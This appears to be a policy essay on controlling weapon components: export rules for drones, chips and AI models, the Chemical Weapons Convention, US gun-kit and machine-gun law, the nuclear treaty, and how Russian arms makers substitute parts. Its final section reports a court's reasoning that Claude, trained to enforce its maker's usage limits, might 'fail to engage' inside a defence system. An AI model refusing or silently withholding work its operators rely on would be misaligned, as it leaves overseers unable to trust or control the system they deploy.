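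However, the American military end-use rule is not a complete catch-all. It covers these drones through a list of product codes, so BIS had to add the drones whose controls were newly eased, along with their software and technology, to the list to keep them covered.

The larger difficulty is that a manufacturer who sells to a distributor may not know that the distributor resells to an army. Wilson Sonsini advises drone companies that end-use certificates may now be worth obtaining in many cases, but a certificate is only as reliable as the buyer who signs it. Catch-all controls therefore work best when a government has intelligence about a particular purchaser and passes it on to the seller.

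### When a controlled part goes into something else

A controlled part often becomes a small piece of an ordinary product. The Commerce and State Departments start from opposite principles in deciding whether the part's controls still apply.

When a foreign-made product contains American parts, the Commerce Department mostly looks at those parts' share of the product's value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out this de minimis rule. US export rules generally do not apply to a foreign product if controlled American content makes up 25 percent or less of its value, or 10 percent or less for a few countries under the strictest US restrictions. A foreign drone worth $10,000 can therefore contain up to $2,500 of controlled American parts before the rules apply to most sales abroad, but only $1,000 for a sale to one of those countries.

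Value is a convenient measure because companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor guide to what a part does. A cheap guidance chip may matter more than an expensive airframe. BIS therefore sets no minimum value in some cases. Most American parts on its military list bring a finished product under US rules in any quantity if the product is going to a country under a US arms embargo. Some foreign chip-making machines bound for such countries come under US rules if they contain a single American chip of a listed type.

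Under the State Department's *22 CFR Part 120*, an item on the Munitions List stays under the arms export rules after someone builds it into a product that is not on the list, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Exporters call this the see-through rule. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020) reports that the department said in its 2020 guidance that a controlled component does "not lose its identity" inside a larger system. A single controlled part can thus bring an entire airliner under the arms export rules, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule*.

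Boeing learned this from the QRS-11, a motion-sensing gyro chip about an inch across that sold for less than $2,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses*, the chip was part of a backup system that keeps an artificial horizon for airline pilots. It also helped guide the Maverick missile. In 1993 the State Department decided that the chip had "significant military utility" and required licences for its export.

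Between 2000 and 2003 Boeing exported 94 commercial jets containing the chip without the required licences. Nineteen went to China, to which US law specifically forbids exports of listed defence items. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006), Boeing continued even after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers advised that the department had no jurisdiction. In March 2006 Boeing settled for $15 million, then the largest fine on a company under the Arms Export Control Act.

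Boeing's executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get one than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart. They were right about the economics. The chip made up about one thirty-thousandth of the aircraft's price, so it would have counted for almost nothing under a value test like the Commerce Department's. But the government punished Boeing largely for ignoring the State Department's orders, which the argument did not excuse.

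The reasoning behind the 2026 drone rule shows when Boeing's argument fails. A thermal imager is easy to remove from a cheap drone, and the drone costs little more than the imager alone, so someone might well buy the drone for the imager, whereas nobody buys an airliner for a gyro chip. A see-through rule makes sense when the larger product is a cheap and practical way to get the part, but the State Department's version applies whatever the larger product costs.

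The government eventually made an exception for the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004), a rule that took effect in February 2004, moved certain versions to Commerce Department control once they were inside an airliner's standby instruments. The bare chip stayed under the arms rules unless it was going solely into such an instrument. Commerce set no minimum share of American content, so any foreign airliner with the chip remained under US export rules.

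The exception soon became too narrow. By 2007 manufacturers were putting the chip into primary instruments, and Export Law Blog complained that the two departments had not changed their rules together. It also said that similar chips were going into cars. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) extended its own rule to the other instruments.

### AI as the controlled part

Two parts of an AI system, the chips that run it and the trained model, are suited to export control. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It has also restricted the machinery for making such chips, partly based on what the buyer will produce with it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines "advanced-node" chips in a glossary to include logic chips made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less. The policy has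 since loosened. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* noted that the Trump administration had opened a process for licensing high-powered AI chips to China.

Advanced chips satisfy the five conditions better than drone motors but less well than fissile material. Developers of the largest models need them in large numbers, and very few companies can make them. A buyer can partly replace them with a larger number of weaker chips, but this takes more money and electricity. Officials can sort chips by measured performance, but the same chip can train a customer-service program or one that recognises tanks. Chips are also small and valuable, which makes them easy to resell and hard to track.

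For autonomous weapons, the first condition is the problem. A recognition program small enough to run on a drone does not need a data-centre chip on board, and training one takes far less computing than training a large general model. The signature drone needs no trained model. Chip controls can slow a rival's most ambitious AI projects, including military ones, but do little to stop either kind of drone.

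In June 2026 the US government used export controls against finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. An executive order issued in June had asked companies for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis nonetheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

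A model is an unusual part to control because anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. The order could work because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch off access for everyone. The same order to a company that had already published a model for download would not have stopped people from using the copies they already had. Control over a model therefore depends almost entirely on the supplier, and it lasts only while no other supplier offers something as good. Similarly, BIS dropped its national security controls on most drones that fly for less than three hours because buyers could get them elsewhere.

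## When unassembled parts count as the weapon

Export rules treat a thermal camera or a gyro chip as a part, which a company may sell with the right licence. Some other laws treat the parts as the weapon, so a person who holds them may already be breaking the ban. Without such a law, a maker can avoid a ban on a finished weapon by leaving the last step undone and keeping the pieces in separate rooms. It is difficult to decide when a collection of objects has become a weapon, especially in a case like the kit, where most of the boxes hold things that a hobbyist might own.

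### Chemical weapons stored in pieces

Binary munitions made this problem urgent for the diplomats who negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. These weapons use two ingredients that are less dangerous apart and form the poison only when someone uses the weapon. If a treaty banned only shells filled with poison, an army could store the ingredients in separate depots and truthfully report that it had no chemical weapons.

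Article II of the convention, as published by OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, prevents this. It defines chemical weapons as any of the following, "together or separately":

- toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities consistent with it;
- munitions and devices specifically designed to kill or harm by releasing those chemicals;
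- equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions and devices.

A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic chemical, and the definition expressly includes the key component of a binary system. An empty shell designed for poison counts as a chemical weapon, and so does a precursor intended for that shell, even if it is stored in another country. The convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, so a party can violate it without ever assembling the parts.

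The definition has one test for chemicals and another for hardware. A chemical is the same substance whether a factory or an army owns it, so its legal status has to depend on what the owner intends to do with it. A shell built to release poison usually differs from other shells, so its design gives an inspector some evidence.

If an army plans to spread poison with an ordinary crop sprayer, the poison is a chemical weapon under Article II, but the sprayer is not, because nobody designed it specifically for that job. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide for general readers, also counts civilian items that someone uses or intends for chemical weapons use, but the treaty text is the better authority. Leaving the sprayer out of the definition does little harm, since the convention separately bans military preparations to use chemical weapons, and the sprayer's owner would already be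 breaking the convention by holding the poison.

### The purpose criterion and the Schedules

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. Under Article II, these identify chemicals for verification, so they determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The prohibition comes from the purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical, listed or not.

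A chemical's place on the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules does not determine whether it is a weapon. Chlorine is on none of the Schedules because industry uses it so widely, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and international investigators concluded in 2014 that attackers had done so in Syria. The nitrogen mustards are on Schedule 1, the most restrictive list, but doctors have used one of them to treat cancer.

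In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by the Soviet Union, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. None of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules listed these agents at the time. The convention's members agreed to add them to Schedule 1 only in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. If the convention had banned only listed chemicals, a government could have argued in 2018 that the substance was legal. But the substance was already a chemical weapon under the convention's purpose criterion, because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose.

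Under the official guidelines for Schedule 1, one ground for adding a chemical is that someone has already developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon "as defined in Article II" (OPCW, 2019). A chemical can therefore count as a weapon before it is listed.

Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 still mattered. Governments may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts and for a few purposes, such as medical research and protection against chemical attack, and they must declare the facilities that make them. Before the listing, a laboratory that made a Novichok agent as a weapon was breaking the convention, but the rules for declaring Schedule 1 laboratories to inspectors did not apply to it. Inspectors need the list to know where to start, and the purpose criterion covers chemicals that the list's drafters had not heard of.

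Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted purposes and prohibits all others. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against toxic chemicals, and law enforcement, including riot control. Military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity are also permitted, so an army may own poisonous rocket fuel. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare, even if the canisters are identical.

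### A gun kit and the meaning of "weapon"

American courts have had to decide when parts count as a weapon under a law with no phrase like "together or separately". The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold licences, keep records, check buyers' backgrounds and sell only guns with serial numbers. It defines a firearm as any weapon that will fire a projectile using an explosion, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also counts the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm.

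Companies began selling kits that let buyers finish a gun at home, and some argued that the Act did not apply to them. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated kits as firearms if a buyer could readily complete them. The rule also covered some unfinished frames and receivers.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools.

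Gorsuch reasoned that people ordinarily call an unfinished manuscript a novel and an unassembled flat-pack purchase a table, as long as its purpose is clear. He thought "weapon" could work the same way, since a rifle in pieces for cleaning is still a weapon. He also compared the kit with a starter gun, which the Act expressly counts as a weapon even though it normally fires blanks and an unskilled person may need most of an hour to convert it. If that counts as ready conversion, he reasoned, a kit that takes less than half an hour must count too. He applied similar reasoning to unfinished frames and noted that ATF had regulated some of them for decades.

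The majority did not say how incomplete a kit must be before it stops being a weapon. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The challengers had attacked the rule on its face, arguing that the Act never covers kits or unfinished frames, so the government could win by showing that the Act sometimes covers them. ATF conceded that the Act does not cover loose triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines.

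Justice Thomas, who had written the majority opinion in *Garland v. Cargill* a year earlier, dissented. His best argument was that Congress wrote "combination of parts" into its definitions of silencers and destructive devices, and an earlier gun law had covered "any part or parts" of a firearm, but the 1968 definition of an ordinary firearm has no such words. This suggests that Congress left them out on purpose. He also objected that the rule allowed ATF to consider a seller's tools, instructions and marketing materials. In its guidance, ATF pictured two unfinished receivers at the same stage and classified only the one sold with finishing tools as a firearm.

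Thomas also warned that if an object counts as whatever someone can convert it into, the government might classify ordinary AR-15 rifles as machine guns. The majority answered that the machine-gun law is a different statute with different wording, and that the government had disclaimed that reading.

Justice Alito's dissent was narrower. He doubted that the Court should have applied such a demanding test to the challengers, but he agreed that the Act covers a kit as complete as Polymer80's. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that a box of parts can be a firearm. They disagreed over how to judge a rule that also covers kits that are less clearly firearms. Thomas's comparison of definitions is strongest on that question, because the Act's text gives almost no guidance on where to draw the line.

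### The rule in 2026

The Trump administration kept the Biden-era gun rule. In an email quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*, a Justice Department lawyer wrote that the government had decided to maintain its definition of frame and receiver.

On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal district judge in Texas, held ATF's rule unconstitutional. According to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026), he could do so because the Supreme Court had decided only whether ATF had the authority to issue it. O'Connor found that the rule infringes the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, since Americans have traditionally been free to make their own guns. He rejected the government's comparison to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder because those laws dealt with accidental explosions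 and faulty products, whereas the rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them.

O'Connor also struck down the rule because he found it vague. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expense and the availability of parts, to judge whether someone can readily finish an item. Clements (2026), in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*, quotes O'Connor's objection that the factors never fix the point at which a "hunk of metal or plastic" becomes a firearm. Gorsuch had raised the same problem with his heap of sand, but left it for later cases.

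In a separate opinion in *VanDerStok* in 2025, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a business acting in good faith might struggle to tell which kits count as firearms. He was somewhat reassured that the government can punish most violations only if the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. Justice Sotomayor was less worried, since a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF for a decision.

O'Connor's order protects only Defense Distributed, a company that sells some of these products, and the members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The rule still applies to everyone else. In late August the Justice Department was deciding whether to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026).

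### Machine guns and combinations of parts

Congress dealt with parts much more directly in the law on machine guns. When ATF revised its regulations in May 2026, it restated the definition, which AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026) quotes in full. Besides the complete gun and its frame or receiver, the definition covers:

- a single part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun;
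- a combination of parts designed and intended for such a conversion;
- any combination of parts from which someone can assemble a machine gun, if one person possesses or controls them.

The tests get looser as the evidence from the parts gets stronger. A single part could have many uses, so it counts only if conversion is its sole purpose. A set of conversion parts need only be designed and intended for conversion. The definition does not mention intent for a complete set of machine gun parts, because someone who has them all effectively has a machine gun.

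AmmoLand, a gun rights site, fears that a future administration could use this wording against parts kits. Its complaint is with Congress, which wrote the clauses on combinations of parts into the statute in 1968 and added the clause on single parts in 1986. The wording is meant to regulate kits that contain a complete set of machine-gun parts.

The machine-gun law's clause on complete sets applies to anyone who ends up with all the parts, even a buyer who got each one from a different shop. The Gun Control Act may not cover that buyer, because it mostly imposes duties on sellers, and a shop that sells only a barrel has not sold a firearm.

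A clause without an intent requirement can also apply to people who have a lawful use for what they own. The Supreme Court faced a related problem in a 1992 case that Thomas discusses in his *VanDerStok* dissent. Thompson/Center Arms sold a pistol and a conversion kit that a buyer could use to make either a lawful long rifle or a short-barrelled rifle, which is subject to a special tax. The company won. Three justices found the law ambiguous and resolved the ambiguity in the company's favor, as courts do with criminal statutes. Justice Scalia, concurring, noted that the definition of a rifle, unlike that of a machine gun, does not mention combinations of parts.

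Regulating the parts does not close a gap in the definition of the whole weapon. Under *Cargill*, a rifle with a bump stock attached is not a machine gun, so the bump stock is not a conversion part, however fast it lets the rifle fire.

The machine-gun law has so far remained in place through a year of changes to American gun regulation. In October 2026 ATF stopped requiring approval and registration for silencers and short-barrelled guns, but National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* (2026) notes that machine guns were unaffected. A separate Fifth Circuit case, *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), challenges the federal ban on possessing newer machine guns. On 4 November the judges voted nine to eight against sending it straight to the full court.

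### "Manufacture" and nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon or list its parts. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture" either. On the narrowest reading, a government could make every component and still comply with the treaty until it assembled them.

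The United States rejected that reading before the treaty took effect. In July 1968 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that no general definition could deal with every case. He proposed judging an activity by its purpose, so that facts showing it was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components that could only be relevant to such a device. Enriching uranium or stockpiling nuclear material for a peaceful programme would not, if done under international safeguards.

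Foster's statement resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's approach but has much less authority, because it was one government's explanation to its own legislature and the nuclear treaty's members have never adopted it as a binding interpretation. It also starts from a more lenient presumption, treating safeguarded nuclear material as lawful unless other facts point to a bomb, whereas the chemical treaty treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose.

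Japan, for example, holds more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian power programme, most of it stored in Britain and France. Some analysts see the stock as a hedge that would let Japan build weapons quickly if it chose to. But the plutonium is under safeguards and Japan has an energy policy that explains the stock, so it is lawful under Foster's test whatever its strategic value.

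Iran is the harder case. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. Such studies are not "manufacture" if the word means making a bomb or its components, but they are evidence of a violation if purpose is the test. The US government had already concluded in 2005 that Iran was violating Article II.

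South Africa built six nuclear devices and kept the sections of each in separate vaults. When President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993, he still described them as six completed devices. South Africa had dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so nobody had to decide whether weapons stored in pieces would have broken the treaty.

### The drone in boxes

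No treaty yet bans the signature drone, but a drafter could borrow any of these four approaches to ban it. Each treats the kit differently, and the differences are easier to see when a buyer orders the parts from several sellers.

| Model for the rule | What makes parts count as the weapon | The kit, if its boxes come from several sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Special design for hardware; purpose for ordinary materials | The warhead and stored signatures count alone; the motors and camera count only if the drafter extends the purpose test to them |
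| Gun Control Act, after *VanDerStok* | A seller offers a nearly complete kit with an obvious function | Probably no single seller has sold a weapon |
| Machine-gun law | One person controls a full set of parts | The kit counts once the buyer has every box |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, on Foster's test | Evidence of purpose, including parts with no other use | The stored signatures count against the buyer; the other boxes need further evidence |

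A drafter could also use any of the four for the trained drone, because none of them depends on whether the recognition software is a trained model or a stored pattern.

The machine-gun model deals most firmly with a buyer who splits the order, but it suits drones badly. Few people own a complete set of machine-gun parts by accident, whereas thousands of hobbyists own everything in the drone kit except the warhead and the signatures. The rule would work for drones only if the full set had to include a part that few civilians own, and the buyer could then leave that part until last. A purpose test avoids this weakness because it can apply to the ordinary parts before the rare one arrives.

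### Proving what the parts are for

A purpose test can be hard to enforce because purpose is in someone's mind, and a person with a prohibited purpose will lie about it. A rule based on capability or design at least gives an inspector something to examine. Under a purpose test, officials can try to infer purpose from quantities, combinations of parts and records, but each of these works only in some cases.

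The Chemical Weapons Convention names quantity as evidence. A company that holds a toxic precursor for making medicine should have roughly as much as the medicine requires, and if it has many times more, it has to explain the surplus. Officials can therefore compare stock with stated use instead of relying on a confession. This comparison fails when civilian demand is enormous, as with chlorine, because a diverted quantity is hard to distinguish from normal trade, and when the prohibited use needs very little, as in the Salisbury attack. For drones, quantity is useful evidence about an army's supplier with thousands of motors, but tells officials almost nothing about one buyer with four.

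When each item is ordinary, the combination is better evidence than any single item. A camera alone proves nothing, but a camera with a warhead and a file of military vehicle signatures is hard to explain as a hobby. Gorsuch relied on the same inference when he pointed out that the Polymer80 kit held all the necessary parts and was called "Buy Build Shoot". But a careful buyer can hide the combination by using several names or by getting the revealing part last. Officials then need information from several sellers, and usually nobody is responsible for putting it together.

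Records can be the strongest evidence, since they show what people planned before they had a reason to disguise it. The IAEA's findings about Iran drew on documents as well as interviews and samples. Thomas's complaint about marketing materials makes sense under the Gun Control Act's definition of a frame, where the question is what a piece of metal is, because it is odd for a brochure to change that. But a brochure can show what the seller expects the buyer to do with the metal. Lawmakers who want officials to use such evidence should therefore write an explicit purpose test instead of stretching the definition of the object.

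The amount of evidence needed depends on who has to prove what. In a criminal trial the prosecutor must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and an innocent explanation that the jury finds plausible is a defence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exception for permitted purposes in practice pushes the holder to account for the material, and member states must declare relevant facilities and accept inspections. Even so, governments have been reluctant to challenge each other. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

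A purpose test rarely stops a careful actor early, when the parts are few and ordinary, but it lets officials act once evidence accumulates, without waiting for someone to assemble the weapon. In the kit, the strongest evidence of purpose is the file of stored signatures, because a hobbyist has no use for the heat pattern of a particular armoured vehicle. General vehicle-recognition software would be much weaker evidence.

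## How weapon makers respond when one part is controlled

Controlling one part of a weapon makes that part more expensive, slower to get, or legally riskier to obtain, but it does not make anyone want the weapon less. The maker then decides whether to accept these burdens or find another way to do the same job. How much the control achieves depends heavily on how good the alternative is.

### A small model of the maker's choice

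This model uses made-up figures, purely to illustrate the reasoning. A maker can get a part at cost *a*. It could also build the weapon without that part, using some other component or method, at a higher cost *b*. A government then controls the part, which adds *t* to the cost of getting it, through licence delays, smugglers' margins and the risk of prosecution. The maker compares *a* + *t* with *b* and takes the cheaper route, so:

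rise in the maker's cost = the smaller of *t* and *b* − *a*

Let *a* be 10 and *t* be 20, so the controlled part now costs 30. If the alternative costs 14, the maker switches to it and pays 4 more than before. If the alternative costs 200, the maker keeps using the controlled part and pays 20 more. The control is equally strict in both cases but costs the maker five times as much in the second.

The effect of tougher enforcement also depends on the cost of the alternative. Doubling *t* to 40 changes nothing when the alternative costs 14, because the maker has already stopped using the part. When the alternative costs 200, doubling *t* doubles the burden on the maker, and further increases add to it until *t* reaches 190.

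A maker who pays *t* is usually using diversion, getting the same controlled part through another channel such as a reseller abroad. A maker who pays *b* − *a* is substituting a different part, supplier or method. Customs officers and investigators can make diversion more expensive, but they can do little about a maker who no longer needs the part.

The model's main weakness is that it holds *b* fixed. A maker that invests in an alternative usually gets better at it, so *b* tends to fall the longer a control lasts.

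### What investigators found in the wreckage

Russia has faced heavy restrictions on buying electronics since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many parts in the debris of its missiles and drones carry a maker's mark and a date. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a September study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) written jointly with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), presents evidence from these parts. CAR's field teams photograph the remains, record the markings and ask manufacturers whom they sold each part to. They have documented well over 12,000 components since the invasion.

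In the study's sample of 3,211 parts, about 36 percent of those in Russian missiles were Russian, compared with 7 percent of those in Russian drones.

The drones Russia uses most are based on the Shahed 136, an Iranian design. CAR examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 of these drones, some made in Iran and some in Russia, and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those came from companies based outside Russia and Iran. Some of the unidentified parts may also be Russian, but even if all of them were, at least two-thirds of the total would still be foreign.

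A Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv in August 2024 is a counterexample. Its markings suggest that the factory built it between April and June of that year. The investigators sorted 466 of its parts by year of manufacture. Russian parts made up 29 percent of those made in 2021, before the invasion, 90 percent of those made in 2023, and 94 percent of those made in 2024.

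Much of this is probably substitution, but the evidence comes from a single missile, and the dates may mislead. A foreign chip that passes through several resellers takes longer to arrive than a Russian-made one. A missile built in spring 2024 might therefore contain few foreign parts dated 2024 even if Russia was still ordering plenty of them. Delay is a weaker explanation for the 2023 dates, since a chip made that January had more than a year to arrive. One Shahed that fell in April 2023 contained a three-month-old voltage converter from a Chinese company.

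Older evidence also suggests caution about the 94 percent. Wisconsin Project's *Shortfalls and Improvisation*, a survey of Russia's missile use, notes that Russia continued to depend on foreign parts despite state programmes, begun in 2008, to build up a domestic industry. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals foreign components in Russian weapons* (2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence service as saying in October that Russian missiles and drones still relied on foreign chips. The service has an interest in tighter sanctions, but its claim fits what CAR found in the drones.

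Limits in CAR's data affect all of these figures. Its teams see only some of the wreckage, in varying condition. A brand does not show where a chip was made, and some of the parts are counterfeit. The largest gap is that debris comes only from completed weapons, so it shows that some parts got through but not how many failed to, or how many missiles Russia would have built without the restrictions.

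### The same part from another seller

Much of the foreign supply appears to be diversion. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for several Russian missiles, used to buy navigation equipment from a European subsidiary. Those purchases stopped immediately after February 2022, and its purchases from a company in China rose sharply.

CAR also traced parts from a North Korean missile to a manufacturer in the European Union that had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor's records listed three Chinese wholesalers as customers, one of which had attended trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. Manufacturers and governments often told CAR that no export control had covered a part at the time of sale, so finding one in a missile does not always mean somebody broke a rule.

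CAR found that hundreds of separate supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors. Enforcement officials could therefore raise *t* for many parts at once by watching those few companies closely.

Governments have also drawn up a Common High Priority List, which names 50 customs categories of goods that Russia's arms industry seeks. CAR checked the list against parts from the Kh-69, the Shahed drones and a North Korean missile, and fewer than 10 percent fell outside it. Hayes argues that the list's greatest limitation is that many of the simpler goods on it are made in countries that do not apply it. A Russian buyer who cannot divert an American voltage regulator can substitute a Chinese one, and closer scrutiny of American distributors does not prevent this.

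Hayes would rather add a catch-all control that also applies when an exporter only has reason to suspect a prohibited use. He concedes that this would not cover parts made outside the participating countries either.

### Designing the part out

Commercial satellites are the best-known case of a manufacturer advertising that its product contained no controlled parts. In 1999, after a scandal over American companies' help to Chinese rocket engineers, the United States put communications satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's arms export rules. Under the see-through rule, a few American components could then prevent a European satellite from being launched on a Chinese rocket.

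Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, responded by marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", and China launched several of them from 2007. American satellite companies complained that the rules were costing them sales while China bought from Europe.

The substitution was less complete than the label suggested. In 2013 the State Department reached an $8 million settlement with Aeroflex, an American electronics company, over unlicensed exports that included parts for these satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product line. By then Congress had allowed the president to move commercial satellites back under the Commerce Department's looser controls, and most of them moved in 2014. The episode supports both sides of the argument over such rules, because they pushed a foreign competitor to design out American parts, but the competitor found it hard to remove every one.

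Drone makers in the Ukraine war have replaced a whole method instead of a part. Pilots fly most small attack drones by radio, and both armies jam the signal. Some drones use recognition software to stay on target after the link fails. Others unspool a thin optical fibre behind them that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Russia put fibre drones into wide use in 2024, and Ukraine soon adopted them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, and the drone needs no onboard recognition because the pilot can see the target until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range, and can snag or break.

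If a government tried to stop jam-resistant drones by controlling the chips that run recognition software, makers could switch to drones that a person steers through a fibre-optic cable, and these would still get through jamming. The control would have worked if the government objected to machines choosing whom to attack, since a person would now make that choice. If it wanted fewer drone strikes, the control would help only as far as the cable's extra weight and the drones' shorter range reduced them.

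### A drug market as an analogy

Economists have measured the effect of cutting off an ingredient more closely for drugs than anyone has for weapons. In 1995 the US authorities shut down two companies that supplied much of the precursor chemicals for methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

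The effects were large but short-lived. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months. In the longer run, according to Brookings (2024), production moved to large operations in Mexico, purity-adjusted prices fell, and makers could use a wide range of substitute precursors.

An army has to test a redesigned missile before it can rely on it, which should make substitution slower for weapon makers than for drug producers. But a government at war can pay for new factories and protect its buyers from prosecution more easily than any drug producer can. The drug case is therefore weak evidence about how long a control on weapon parts would last. It is better evidence that early assessments can be very wrong, since the policy looked very successful after its first two months.

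### When the supplier refuses

A company can also withhold its own product or limit its uses. The AI company Anthropic did this in 2026 and ended up in court against the U.S. government. The undisputed facts appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive published an open letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense"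 but objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. In the model's terms, he was claiming that *b* was barely higher than *a*.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months for the changeover. That night, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, a competitor, had a deal for the Pentagon's classified network.

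OpenAI, the new supplier, said it had the same limit. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and adds that its models run only in the cloud, while an autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The published contract wording is narrower. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit's scope therefore depends on the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic's version would have applied regardless of them.

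The Pentagon signed a new supplier in hours but took more than seven months to replace the old one. Scientific American reported that technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately and that any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on classified networks. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

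According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the department said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its own deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had used Claude as recently as the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and that it had been embedded in Maven.

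Two courts have since disagreed about the designation, which rested on two different statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

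MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through how it trained Claude, so a defence system that relied on the model might "fail to engage". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had written the statute against threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

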